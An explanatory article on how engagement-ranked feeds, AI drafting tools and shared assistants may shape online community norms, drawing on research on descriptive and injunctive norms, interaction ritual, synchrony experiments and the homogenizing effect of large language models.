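# How AI feeds and shared assistants change the norms of online communities

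## What norms are and where AI enters online communities

An online community is a group of people who meet mostly through a shared website or app, such as a forum for amateur photographers, a patients' support group or a subreddit (a topic board on the site Reddit). Like other groups, it has norms, which are shared standards of behaviour. Many communities write some of these down as rules, and volunteer moderators remove posts that break them. Members learn the rest from one another, by noticing what people post and how others respond. AI systems now affect much of what members notice, because they choose the posts at the top of a feed, reword members' messages, answer questions that members used to ask each other, and help moderators with the rules. Researchers disagree about whether this makes communities more alike, splits them into camps or changes very little, partly because they use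 the word "norm" for several different things.

### What people do, what they approve of, and what they think others approve of

*A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) distinguishes two kinds of norm. A descriptive norm is what members of a group commonly do, and an injunctive norm is what they approve or disapprove of. If most replies to beginners' pictures on a photography forum are one curt line, curtness is a descriptive norm there. If the same members think a beginner deserves a reason with every criticism, that is an injunctive norm, even though they break it every day. People confuse the two because they usually do what they approve of. But newcomers follow descriptive norms because they take common behavior as evidence of what is sensible, and injunctive norms because they expect praise or punishment.

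The three psychologists tested their theory in a hospital parking garage. They either cleaned the floor or covered it with litter, put handbills under windscreen wipers and watched what 139 returning drivers did with them. When the floor was littered, 41% of drivers threw the handbill down, compared with 11% when it was clean. The difference was larger when an accomplice had just dropped a handbill in front of the driver (54% against 6%) than when the accomplice had only walked past (32% against 14%). The drop from 14% to 6% on the clean floor could be chance, though the overall pattern is not. Seeing one person litter seems to have drawn drivers' attention to the floor, which showed what everybody else had done. Norms guide people mainly when something brings them to mind, so it matters who or what directs attention on a forum. In *A Social Norms Approach to Youth Social Media Design*, Kim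 (2026) applies both kinds of norm to platforms, where visible metrics such as like counts draw attention to what people do and default settings signal what they should do.

A perceived norm is what a member believes others do or approve of, and it can be badly wrong. Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025), in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, asked Americans what share of Reddit accounts had posted at least one severely toxic comment over 18 months. The average guess was about 40%, but the true figure was 3%. The size of the error depends on how strictly toxicity is defined (the true figure rises to 33% under the loosest definition tested), but people guessed too high under every definition. They were much better at guessing how much the toxic accounts post. That 3% of accounts wrote 33% of everything on Reddit, toxic or not, and participants in the first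 survey guessed 38%. People seem to count posts and imagine a separate person behind each one.

Pluralistic ignorance is an error about norms in which many members wrongly believe that most others disagree with them. Suppose most people on the photography forum dislike harsh replies. Each of them sees a few harsh replies a day with no objection underneath, concludes that the others don't mind, and stays quiet too. Everyone else then takes that silence as further evidence that others don't mind. Lee and colleagues found something similar in their survey, where participants underestimated how widely other Americans shared their wish for less harmful content. Kim describes teenagers who want to post earnestly but hold back because they expect their peers to judge them for trying too hard.

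Correcting such an error in private may not be enough to change how people act, because it does not create common knowledge. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. If a moderator messages each member separately to say that four in five members dislike harsh replies, every member learns this but can't tell whether the others read the message. If the moderator instead pins the result to the top of the front page and two hundred members comment under it, a person who objects to the next harsh reply can expect the others to know why.

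### How a newcomer learns a norm

Someone who joins the forum starts by watching. Prentice and Paluck's *Social change via social norms* describes perceived norms as hypotheses that people keep testing against what they observe. After seeing three curt replies, the newcomer guesses that curtness is usual, then becomes less sure after seeing a long, patient critique. Newcomers often bring their first hypotheses from other communities. Kiene, Monroy-Hernández and Hill's *Surviving an "Eternal September"* (2016) examines r/nosleep, a subreddit for horror stories that readers treat as true. Newcomers broke its norms by linking to outside material, which is normal elsewhere on Reddit, and by labelling stories as fiction.

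Then the newcomer sees what happens to people who break a norm. According to McDonald and Crandall's (2015) review, groups tend to start by talking to the offender to bring them back into line, then lower their status or exclude them if talking fails and the norm matters. On a forum, this might mean a corrective reply, then downvotes, then a ban. Newcomers also learn from rewards. On Reddit, according to *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?* (2024), people whose posts received upvotes went on to write fewer norm-breaking posts than they would have otherwise. The effect was stronger for newer accounts, and newcomers' later posts also resembled the rewarded one more closely. Even outsiders can infer unwritten norms from votes. For *Follow the Rules (or Not)* (2026), a study of AI-generated support in online health communities, three coders compared high-scoring and low-scoring comments on 50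 posts where scores varied widely, and wrote down what each community seemed to want.

Reading the rules is the quickest way to learn a community's norms because rules state injunctive norms outright, but they cover only part of what members expect. Tankard and Paluck's *Norm perception as a vehicle for social change* (2016) treats institutional signals, such as rules, as one source of perceived norms, along with the behaviour of individuals and summary information about the group. On a forum, vote totals and view counts constantly provide such summaries.

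Newcomers could also change the group they join. *Modeling Group Socialization in Online Communities* (Koshy, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared the two directions of influence in 112 subreddits. It modelled each member's comments as a mixture of the subreddit's own vocabulary and the vocabularies of other subreddits where the member had been active a month earlier. It tested this mixture against a model in which everyone fully adopts the local language and one in which nobody adopts it at all. On perplexity, which roughly measures how badly a model predicts new text, the mixture scored 659, full conformity 735 and no conformity 822. Most of the mixture's lead over full conformity comes from August 2018, and in the other six months the two scores are within about 2% of each other. So communities shape newcomers a good deal more than newcomers shape communities, at least in vocabulary, which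 is only a stand-in for norms.

The pull also varies by community. In a separate analysis of nine subreddits, Koshy and colleagues estimated that local language made up 85% of comments in three communities they had expected to be strict and 40% in three they had expected to be loose. The strict group included r/AskHistorians, where the rules demand direct, well-sourced answers. The main comparison uses comments from 2018, before newcomers could ask a chatbot how to word a first post.

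### Four places where AI enters

**Ranking posts.** Engagement-based ranking orders a feed by the clicks, replies, viewing time and other reactions that a model predicts for each post. For each candidate post, the model uses the reader's past behaviour to estimate the probability of each kind of reaction. The system then multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds the results to get the post's score. The documentation that X (2026) released with the code of its "For You" feed lists fifteen such actions, from likes and replies to blocks and reports, which carry negative weights. Twitter, as X was then called, once published weights of 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like, which *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reuses in a simulation. Suppose a patient critique has a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, while a harsh one has a 5% chance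 of each. Under these weights, the patient critique scores 0.5 × 0.20 + 13.5 × 0.01 = 0.235 and the harsh one scores 0.5 × 0.05 + 13.5 × 0.05 = 0.70. The harsh post ranks higher, although readers are only a quarter as likely to like it.

Nobody outside X can say whether the feed still favours replies this heavily. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, found 30 ranking weights in the company's 2025 code, all set to zero because X keeps the real values elsewhere. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* reports the same problem with the January 2026 release. Other sites differ in the details of their ranking. On Reddit's r/popular feed, *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025) found that comments and recent votes kept posts near the top while age pushed them down. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) explain in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the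 Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that these systems all treat a reaction as a sign that the reader wants to see the post. A newcomer who learns by watching therefore sees a selection of conduct that favours whatever gets reactions.

**Drafting and editing.** Researchers use the term "AI-mediated communication" for messages that an AI system has drafted, edited, summarized or explained. For example, a member might type "this is a terrible photo", then post an assistant's suggested replacement, "the exposure could use some work". Other members see only the milder version. The descriptive norm moves slightly towards politeness, even though the writer may approve of harshness as much as before.

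**Answering questions.** A shared assistant is one AI model that many members consult, privately or in public threads. Someone who asks it "is it rude to criticize a beginner's picture here?" is told an injunctive norm without having watched how members behave. The answer may fit the forum, or it may describe general good manners that the forum does not share. If the exchange is private, other members also lose a chance to see the question and argue about it.

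**Writing and enforcing rules.** A moderator can ask a model to draft a forum's rules, and a platform can let a model apply them, as X does. The X code that Bekavac and Mayer examined contains filters, off by default, for removing posts that Grok, the company's language model, has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence. The code doesn't define spam, so neither auditors nor members can tell what qualifies. When a filter removes a post, the person who posted it and any bystanders learn less than they would from a corrective reply.

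### A forum with two camps

Members of the photography forum might split over harsh replies, with a blunt camp that thinks harshness keeps standards up and a gentle camp that thinks it drives beginners away. The first row of the table below shows how much five people from each camp might approve of harsh replies, on a scale from 0 to 10. The other two rows show two ways the forum might develop. All the numbers are invented.

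| State of the forum | Blunt camp | Gentle camp | Spread inside each camp | Gap between camps | Spread across the forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 2.0 | 2 | 3.0 |
| Divided | 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 | 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 | 0.4 | 6 | 9.4 |
| Merged | 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 | 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

Spread here means the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, and the gap is the difference between the two camps' means. When the camps are the same size, the spread across the forum equals the average spread inside the camps plus the square of half the gap, so it can grow even as each camp becomes more uniform. In the divided forum it has grown because the gap has tripled, although each camp has become five times as uniform.

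Homogenization means that members, camps or whole communities become more alike in what they do or approve of. Polarization means that the gap between the norms of two camps widens, even if each camp becomes more uniform. The divided forum shows homogenization within camps and polarization between them. A researcher who surveyed only the blunt camp could not tell the divided forum from the merged one, because the camp's spread falls from 2.0 to 0.4 in both.

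The third measure is the error in what members believe others approve of. At the start, the blunt camp's average approval is 6. If members of the gentle camp think it is 9, perhaps because the feed keeps showing them the harshest replies, their error is 3 points, and they believe the gap between the camps is 5 when it is 2. Correcting that belief would remove the error without changing anyone's approval, but members might then try to agree on a rule with people they had dismissed.

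All three measures apply to conduct as well as approval, and can give different results for each. If moderators delete every harsh reply, the two camps soon behave alike in public, but their survey answers may not change.

Affective polarization, meaning dislike of the opposing camp relative to one's own, is another separate matter. Members of the gentle camp could come to loathe the blunt one while the gap in approval stays at 2, or the gap could grow to 6 between people who remain on good terms. Milli and colleagues measured feelings of this kind on Twitter in February 2023. Political posts from the engagement-ranked feed left users feeling somewhat worse about their political opponents (by 0.17 standard deviations) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08) than posts in chronological order did. These results are evidence about affect and don't show which conduct those users had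 come to accept.

### Five views and three questions

Five views compete over what AI does to a forum like this one:

- Norms need ritual and shared attention, so personal feeds and private answers weaken them by taking away the occasions on which members watch the same thing together.
- A shared assistant makes norms converge, because people who get advice and wording from the same model drift towards the same standards.
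- Engagement-ranked feeds divide communities, because they make hostile conduct look common and members then copy what looks common, all the more so under conformist transmission (copying the majority more often than its share of the group alone would predict).
- Rules, members and networks matter more than AI, because moderators, the people who join and the ties between them settle most of what a community accepts.
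- AI can help divided groups agree, for example by drafting statements that both camps accept or through bridging-based ranking, which favours posts that people from opposing camps both value.

They differ on three questions. The first is whether feeds change only what seems normal or also what people do. The second is whether shared assistants make whole communities more alike or only the wording of their posts. The third is whether members who consult an AI system all get the same answer, and whether they all know that the others got it too.

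## The view that norms need ritual and shared attention

A member of the photography forum can know that the others dislike harsh replies and still post one. People who hold the ritual view distinguish knowing a norm from feeling obliged by it. They think the obligation comes from occasions when members attend to the same thing together, notice that the others are attending too, and share some feeling about it. Personal feeds and private answers make such occasions rarer, so AI could spread a norm to everyone on the forum and still leave it with less binding force than before. A norm's spread is the share of members who know it and regard it as the forum's own, and its binding force is how reliably they keep it when doing so requires some sacrifice and how readily they object when someone else breaks it.

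### Why ritual should make a norm bind

Émile Durkheim, a founder of sociology, set out the oldest version of this view in *The Elementary Forms of Religious Life* (1912). He drew on other writers' reports about Aboriginal societies in Australia, whose members spent part of the year in small foraging bands and part in large camps where they held ceremonies. There they sang, danced and shouted together, and each person's excitement raised everyone else's. Durkheim called this collective effervescence. Participants felt a power greater than themselves, and because they did not recognize the gathering as its source, they attached it to the object at the centre of attention, usually the emblem of their clan. The emblem kept some of that power after everyone had gone home, but the feeling wore off, so the group had to meet again. A rule that protects the emblem binds people in a way that useful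 advice does not, because anyone who breaks it seems to attack the group.

Collins, in *Interaction Ritual Chains* (2004), turned Durkheim's idea into a model that covers a chat over coffee as well as a ceremony. It has four ingredients: two or more people are in the same place, they can tell who is taking part and who isn't, they focus on the same thing and know that the others do too, and they share a mood. The shared focus and mood strengthen each other, because people who notice that everyone else is absorbed become more absorbed themselves. If this build-up succeeds, people come away with a feeling of membership, confidence and enthusiasm (which Collins calls emotional energy), and symbols that stand for the group. They also feel that respecting those symbols is right and get angry at people who don't, and this anger is roughly what binding force means here. Energy and symbols fade unless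 later encounters renew them, hence the "chains" of the title.

According to Collins, people at good New Year's Eve parties spend the last hour or two making noise at each other, strangers included, until the whole room is counting down together. At flat parties, guests keep having sensible conversations in small groups, exchange a perfunctory greeting at midnight and say they are tired. Both kinds of party gather people for midnight, but everyone pays attention to everyone else only at the good ones.

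Collins doubted that much of this could happen at a distance. People in a room quickly fall into each other's rhythms, and in a successful conversation the gap between speakers is typically under a tenth of a second. Email has no such rhythm, and Collins thought leaving out greetings and sign-offs degraded relations further. Television does better when it includes crowd noise and close-ups of faces in the crowd, because viewers then respond to people like themselves. Collins predicted that the more of their social life people conduct through distance media, the less solidarity they will feel and the less they will respect shared symbols.

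Collins allowed some exceptions. He thought large, formal rituals survive transmission better than small, spontaneous ones because they use symbols that carry emotion from earlier gatherings, provided that members sometimes meet in person. He also thought engineers might one day build devices that send the right signals from one nervous system to another, and worried that people would find these addictive. He offered all this as hypotheses, "in lieu of systematic evidence".

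In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the game theorist Michael Chwe explained public ceremonies without relying on excitement. Many decisions are coordination problems, in which each person wants to act only if enough others will. For example, a member who would like to object to a harsh reply wants to know that others would back her up, and they want to know the same about her. A ceremony produces this common knowledge in a way private messages can't, because everyone can see everyone else watching. Chwe points to meeting places built as inward-facing circles, and to the repetition in many rituals, which adds no information but reassures each person that the others have heard. He applies the same reasoning to products that people want only if others will have them too, which advertisers pay to promote during the Super Bowl, the most-watched sports broadcast in the United States.

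Chwe would therefore expect a pinned post that two hundred members of a text forum have commented on to serve most of the purposes of a meeting. Collins would consider it a weak substitute however many people read it, because readers don't feel one another's presence.

The anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse argued in *Modes of Religiosity* (2004) that how often people perform a ritual also affects how norms spread. In the doctrinal mode, people often repeat a calm ritual, such as a weekly service. They forget the individual services but learn the script so well that they notice any departure from it, and teachers can pass it on to distant strangers. In the imagistic mode, people go through a rare and intense ritual, such as a frightening initiation. They remember it for life, including who was beside them, and the memory bonds them tightly to those people but hardly at all to anyone else. Frequent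 ritual is therefore better at spreading a norm through a large population, while rare, intense ritual is better at binding a small group. A forum's weekly critique thread is like the weekly service, and the night when a few dozen regulars saved the site from closing would be closer to the initiation.

Joseph Henrich, another anthropologist, gave a reason why members should have to do something in front of each other. His article *The evolution of costly displays, cooperation and religion* (2009) starts from the risk of believing what people say, since a speaker may gain by spreading a belief he does not hold. A careful learner gives more weight to acts that the speaker would have good reason to avoid if he didn't hold the belief. If a man says that a strange mushroom is safe and then eats it, others have good reason to believe him. Henrich called such acts credibility-enhancing displays,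 and rituals include many of them, such as fasting and animal sacrifice. On the forum, an admired member who spends half an hour explaining what went wrong in a beginner's picture shows more conviction than one who upvotes the rule about giving reasons. The explanation is weaker evidence of conviction once readers suspect that an assistant wrote it in ten seconds.

### What happens when people move or speak in time

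Most laboratory tests of these ideas isolate one part of ritual, synchrony (people moving, speaking or attending in time with one another), because experimenters can assign it at random. *Synchrony and Cooperation* (Wiltermuth and Heath, 2009) reports the best-known of these tests. In the first, 30 people walked around a university campus in groups of three, either in step or normally. Each group then played a game in which each member picked a number from 1 to 7 without talking. If all three picked 7, each earned $7.80, but someone who picked 7 while another picked 1 earned only $0.60. Picking 1 guaranteed $4.20, so a player who picked a high number risked earning less if either partner picked a low one.

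In the first round, people who had walked in step picked 5.4 on average, compared with 3.6 for the others. They also reported more trust and more connection with their partners. In later rounds the choices of the two groups did not differ reliably, so the walk seems to have changed what people expected of each other only until they had evidence from earlier rounds.

In the second experiment, 96 people, again in groups of three, listened on headphones to "O Canada", a foreign anthem to these American residents. Some sang in time with each other, some sang and moved plastic cups in time, some sang and moved cups at different tempos because their recordings ran at different speeds, and some sat still and read the words silently. Those in time then earned an average of $5.57 in the number game, compared with $4.90 for those out of time and $4.79 for the silent readers. Adding the cup movements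 to the singing made no difference, which counts against the idea that synchrony works only through large bodily movements such as marching or dancing.

The third experiment repeated the cups task with 105 people but made cooperation costly. Each person had ten tokens per round. A token was worth $0.50 to someone who kept it, while a token given to the common pot paid $0.25 to each of the three players, so giving helped the group but lost the giver money. Contributions usually decline in games like this, and they did among people who had sung out of time. They did not decline among people who had sung in time, who also felt more strongly that they were on the same team.

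None of the three experiments found that synchrony made people happier. Wiltermuth and Heath took this as evidence against collective effervescence as the explanation. This evidence is fairly weak because Durkheim and Collins both count grief and solemnity among the moods that can bind a group, and a question about happiness would not detect them. But the experiments do show that people can come to trust each other more after acting together, even with no measured rise in happiness.

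Cooperating with two partners is not the same as obeying a norm. Dong, Dai and Wyer (2015) studied something closer to it, conformity, in the five experiments of *Actors Conform, Observers React*. People who had acted in synchrony were more likely to go along with others' preferences in a later, unrelated choice, while people who had only watched became less likely to. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to what each group paid attention to. They argue that performers think about the goal of the activity and fall into a habit of copying, while observers notice how little freedom the performers have and react against it. When the experimenters shifted attention between the two, the effects could reverse.

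Gelfand, Caluori and colleagues (2020), in *The cultural evolutionary trade-off of ritualistic synchrony*, tested whether synchrony also makes people keep disagreements to themselves. They had 278 people in 80 small groups chant one-syllable words for six minutes, with group members chanting either the same words or different ones. Each group then chose between companies, and one randomly chosen member had more complete information than the rest. That member shared the extra information in 79% of the groups that had chanted different words, but in only 45% of those that had chanted the same words. Informed members in the same-word groups also repeated their arguments less often (2.2 times on average, compared with 3.4). In an earlier experiment with 149 people, groups that had marched in step wrote less creative stories together than groups that had walked at their own pace, although the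 difference was only narrowly statistically significant.

If these results carry over to communities, ritual can keep people following a norm that few of them approve of. Suppose the forum holds a rousing event at which several popular members mock beginners' pictures. Members who dislike this would be less inclined to speak up after an hour of laughing together than before, so the ritual would make pluralistic ignorance harder to correct. Gelfand and colleagues also review experiments in which synchrony made people more willing to obey harmful instructions, such as blasting a stranger with noise or feeding live pill-bugs into a grinder.

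### Expectation as a rival explanation

*Prosocial Consequences of Interpersonal Synchrony* (Rennung and Göritz, 2016) pooled 60 experiments of this kind. On average, synchrony raised friendly attitudes such as liking by 0.49 standard deviations and helpful behaviour by 0.45. The estimate for helpful behaviour fell to 0.31 after a correction for missing studies, such as unpublished null results. Mogan, Fischer and Bulbulia (2017) pooled 42 studies with 4,327 participants and also found a medium-sized effect on behaviour and a somewhat smaller one on feelings of bonding.

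These averages hide a problem. In most of the experiments, the person running the session knew which participants were supposed to become friendlier, and may have treated them more warmly without meaning to. Rennung and Göritz compared the experiments in which this could happen with those in which the experimenter was blind, meaning unaware of the hypothesis or of who was in which group:

| Outcome | Experimenter knew | Experimenter blind | 95% interval when blind |
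|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes | 0.60 (27 experiments) | 0.31 (11 experiments) | 0.13 to 0.48 |
| Behaviour | 0.63 (17 experiments) | 0.07 (9 experiments) | −0.19 to 0.33 |

Participants have expectations too. In *Expectancy Effects Threaten the Inferential Validity of Synchrony-Prosociality Research*, Atwood, Schachner and Mehr (2022) described the campus walk to 216 people who did not take part in it and asked them to predict how the walkers would feel. They predicted that people who walked in step would feel more connected, more trusting and more like a team, but no happier. Wiltermuth and Heath had reported the same pattern, and the predicted differences were about as large as the real ones. Atwood and colleagues also cite two attempts to repeat the manipulation from Wiltermuth and Heath's third experiment with blind experimenters, neither of which found more cooperation.

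In *The Synchrony-Prosociality Link Cannot Be Explained Away as Expectancy Effect*, Tunçgenç, Bamford and colleagues (2023) replied that the effect on attitudes survives blinding, and that babies, who know nothing about psychology experiments, also respond to synchrony. Fourteen-month-olds who had been bounced in time with an adult were more helpful afterwards, even though different experimenters ran the bouncing and the helping task. In another study, 15-month-olds expected people who moved together to be socially close, but 12-month-olds did not, which suggests that infants learn the expectation from experience. Adults might then predict the effects of synchrony correctly because they have felt them. Tunçgenç and colleagues add that the students in the imagined walk may have guessed what the researchers wanted to hear.

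The reply is persuasive about attitudes but much less so about adult behaviour. Nine blind experiments with an interval from −0.19 to 0.33 can't rule out a modest effect, but they give no good reason to believe in one. Atwood and colleagues asked only about feelings, so their survey doesn't settle the question of behaviour either. This is awkward for the ritual view because a norm's binding force is about what people do. Someone who feels warmly towards the forum but keeps posting one-line put-downs is only weakly bound by its norms.

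Expectations are a bigger problem for Durkheim than for Chwe, however. In the number game, it makes sense to pick 7 if you believe that your partners will. If all three people think that walking in step makes a group cooperative, and each assumes that the others think so too, those beliefs are enough to make them choose higher numbers, even if walking in step has no effect on their nervous systems. The same apparent placebo effect could work in a community, as long as everybody shares the belief.

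Some of the evidence fits this reading. Rennung and Göritz found that synchrony had about twice the effect on behaviour when participants set out to achieve it (0.64) as when it happened by accident (0.31). *Beyond unison* (2026) highlights this difference because overlapping movements should blur the line between self and other whether or not anyone intended them. People also learn more about their partners from deliberate coordination than from accidental coordination. In *Let's Dance Together*, Reddish, Fischer and Bulbulia (2013) had proposed that people who manage to move together learn that their group cooperates well, and therefore expect more cooperation from it.

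Rennung and Göritz also found that synchrony outperformed most comparison activities, but had no clear advantage over those in which people interacted in some other way. Ordinary interaction may therefore explain much of synchrony's effect. In *Does synchronised singing enhance social bonding more than speaking does?*, Savage, Ampiah-Bonney and colleagues designed a global experiment on this question. If talking bonds people as well as singing does, the lack of synchrony in a lively comment thread matters less.

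### Applying the theory to a forum

Suppose the forum's moderators want every criticism to come with a reason. The table shows what the theories above would predict for this norm in five settings. Nobody has tested these predictions side by side.

| Setting | Spread | Binding force |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized feed | Wide but patchy | Weak |
| Live event | Small at first | Strong among those who took part |
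| Trend that nearly everyone sees | Wide | Moderate, and possibly negative among people who only watch |
| Private chat with an assistant | Wide, and even if the answers match | Weakest |
| Assistant answering in a public thread | As wide as the thread's readership | Depends on what members do with the answer |

In a personalized feed, the ranking model picks posts for each member separately. One person sees a reasoned critique with sixty likes on Monday morning, another sees it on Wednesday, and a third gets pictures of birds instead. The first two may both learn that people on the forum usually give reasons. If the feed keeps serving them similar posts, they will learn this well, much as people learn a script in Whitehouse's doctrinal mode. But a congregation hears the same text every week, whereas nobody has checked that these two members are learning the same script. Each can tell from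 the likes that some people approved, but not who they were or whether the rest of the forum ever saw the post. The members are like the guests at the flat New Year party, who were in the same building but talked in separate corners. When a harsh reply appears, a member who knows the norm has little idea whether anyone would support an objection.

At a monthly live event, members log on at eight in the evening to watch a well-known photographer critique their pictures while comments run down the side of the screen. They look at the same picture at the same moment and see each other's reactions within seconds. People know who turned up, which sets those members apart from the rest. They also share moods, such as the hush before a verdict. When an expert spends ten minutes on a beginner's blurred sunset in front of three hundred people, it is the kind of display Henrich had in mind. Collins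 would say that the event lacks only physical presence, but would expect that absence to weaken it a great deal. Chwe would expect it to work nearly as well as a meeting in a hall. Either way, the norm binds those who came and reaches other members later through jokes and catchphrases from the evening.

Suppose members start posting their worst photograph with a paragraph explaining what went wrong, and within a week the idea has reached almost everyone. People see it at different times, but each new post shows that its author has seen earlier ones, so the trend becomes common knowledge without a shared moment. Posting is also a mild costly display, because admitting to a bad picture is slightly embarrassing. A ranking system can help by showing everyone the same posts, whereas a more personalized one would split the audience. But the experiments by Dong and colleagues suggest that members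 who don't join in may start to find the norm oppressive after watching hundreds of others follow it.

A thousand beginners each ask an assistant in a private chat how to comment on a stranger's picture, and each learns that good criticism comes with a reason. This could spread the norm faster than anything else in the table. But the beginners don't know about each other. No member has put effort into the advice or risked their standing on it, and an assistant loses nothing if the advice is wrong for this forum. The chat may well be absorbing, and it has quicker turns than email, so a beginner might come away with some of the confidence that Collins calls emotional energy, but without a group to attach it to. A beginner who then gets a rude reply knows that it was rude by general standards but has no reason to expect this forum to do anything about it.

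When a beginner asks an assistant a question in a public thread, other members can read the answer, and those who comment or vote show each other that they have. If regulars write "yes, we do it that way here" and behave accordingly, they turn general advice into one of the forum's own norms. If they ignore the answer, later readers can see that nobody cared. But before the assistant arrived, the same question might have started an argument among fifteen members about what criticism is for, and such an argument has more of Collins's ingredients for ritual than an instant, complete answer does.

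### Ritual on TikTok and in other online settings

Collins made his predictions before feeds like TikTok's existed. In *Algorithmic Interaction Ritual Chains on TikTok*, Bazan Royuela (2025) applied his theory to them, using digital ethnography to study how people scroll. Whether a video holds viewers' attention depends on their mood, the video's "vibes" and how closely it matches their own lives. Viewers change what comes next by watching, liking or skipping, so a session alternates between stretches that fit their mood and moments that clash with it. Bazan Royuela treats these loops as a kind of ritual between a person and a recommender system.

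This is evidence against the strongest form of Collins's doubt, since people evidently can get focused attention and an emotional reward while alone with a screen. Collins partly anticipated this when he warned about addictive devices. But the ritual that Bazan Royuela describes has only one human participant. The ceremonies Durkheim described made people feel they belonged to a clan because the clan was there, while a recommender that adapts to one viewer's mood offers no obvious group to belong to. Someone could enjoy an evening on TikTok without feeling any more obliged to the other people who saw the same videos.

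Evidence from live remote contact is harder to reconcile with Collins's view. *Synchronous Smiles and Hearts* (2025) reports that guided meditation in pairs increased closeness and generosity both online and in person, though Collins expected small, intimate rituals like this to work least well at a distance. Participants showed their generosity by dividing imaginary money, and the online and in-person sessions belonged to separate studies, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the effect was lost online. Tunçgenç and colleagues cite a virtual reality experiment in which participants felt closer to partners who appeared as computer-generated figures when those figures moved in time with them, even though neither participants nor experimenters knew who was in which condition. Several newer measures in that experiment showed no effect. Still, Collins himself wrote that people whose nervous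 systems synchronized at a distance would get the same effects as people in one room, so by his account, producing those effects through a good enough headset would confirm the theory.

Being online at the same time is not enough, however. *No effects of synchronicity in online social dilemma experiments* (2021) reports experiments in which 1,238 people played cooperation games over the internet. Matching players before they decided and giving them immediate feedback on the outcome made no significant difference to how much they cooperated or how they saw the interaction. The games produced nothing like collective effervescence, but the players were making decisions about money and had little to get excited about together. Collins's model predicts little effect in that situation, even for people sitting side by side. The result counts against the simpler idea that a platform can strengthen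 a community's norms just by making everything happen in real time.

Some text forums maintain demanding norms even though their members don't take part at the same time. Readers of the horror subreddit r/nosleep play along with its stories in writing, at all hours, among strangers. They have three of Collins's four ingredients: a shared focus, a shared mood and a clear line between people who play along and people who don't. r/AskHistorians holds its members to well-sourced answers without the fun of a shared pretence. Both forums have moderators who can remove anything that breaks the rules. These forums may therefore show that a norm can last without ritual if somebody enforces it, but they don't prove that text alone can sustain a ritual.

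A forum with a few thousand members could test Collins against Chwe. It would show the monthly critique live to one random group and as a recording the next day to another, and tell half of each group how many members had watched. Over the following month, researchers would count who objects to harsh replies. If people who saw the recording and knew the audience size object as often as live viewers, common knowledge is enough. If live viewers object more often, Collins was right that people need to watch at the same time, even if he was wrong that they need to be physically together.

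## The view that a shared assistant makes norms converge

According to the ritual view, beginners who each get the same advice in a private chat learn a norm that hardly binds them. People who expect shared assistants to make norms converge focus more on how many versions of a norm survive, and less on how strongly it binds. If members of the photography forum get their advice and wording from one model, their standards should drift towards what that model usually recommends, and the same should happen in every other forum whose members use it.

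Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) argue in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* that language, perspectives and styles of reasoning are narrowing because hundreds of millions of people rely on the same few models. They add that the models tend to reproduce the views of Western, liberal, well-off and highly educated men, and make these views look like a consensus. If that is right, assistants also distort perceived norms, because community members will mistake one group's standards for everybody's.

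### One teacher, many pupils

The idea that a single source makes a group uniform is much older than chatbots. *Cultural Transmission and Evolution* (Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman, 1981) used the mathematics of population genetics to study how beliefs and skills pass between people. Unlike genes, which come only from parents, an idea can pass from one teacher to a whole class. According to *Rates of cultural change and patterns of cultural accumulation in stochastic models* (Aoki, Lehmann and Feldman, 2011), researchers who took up this scheme described change under one-to-many transmission as "very rapid".

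Aoki and colleagues checked this with a model in which group members die one at a time, and each newborn who replaces them copies someone's version of a cultural trait, such as the shape of a handaxe. If newborns in a group of 25 copy a random member, anyone's new idea has a 4% chance of spreading to the whole group. If they all copy one teacher for as long as that teacher lives, the teacher's new idea has a 52% chance and anyone else's has a 2% chance. A teacher's idea that spreads to the whole group takes about 4 generations to do so, compared with 24 under random copying. In a group of 125, it takes about 6 generations with a teacher and 124 with random copying.

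One-to-many transmission therefore lets an idea take over quickly, and Aoki and colleagues found that it leaves people very alike. But it does not speed up change in the long run unless the teacher is unusually inventive, because the greater success of the teacher's ideas is offset by the lower success of everyone else's. If the teacher's idea has a 52% chance of taking over and each of 24 other people's ideas has a 2% chance, the chances add up to 100%, as they do for 25 people with a 4% chance each.

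On this analogy, an update to an assistant is like a teacher's new idea that reaches every user at once. A custom that members invent is unlikely to become established unless it enters the assistant's answers. However, real members also copy each other, and Aoki and colleagues warn that their numbers are useful only for comparing kinds of transmission.

*Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* gives a simple formula for how little variety survives. A population's effective size is the size of a group that would lose variety just as fast if all its members were equally likely to pass on their version of a trait. When only R people can pass on their version, the effective size is R, however many people learn from them. A forum of ten thousand members who learned their manners only from five assistants would lose variety about as fast as a group of five people, and even faster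 if the assistants gave similar answers.

### Similar answers from different models

In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They turned every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, made by companies in different countries, used some of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case. A forum member who switches assistants to get a different view may therefore get a similar one.

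These scores are far above the 0.1 to 0.2 that Jiang and colleagues found for answers to unrelated requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this comparison is too easy, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and probably a length and a tone. When they compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, the typical similarity was still 0.70 to 0.72, about the bottom of the range for answers from different models. But sharing a request doesn't explain all of the similarity, since at least 61% of Jiang and colleagues' same-request pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 20% to 32% of the pairs with different ideas.

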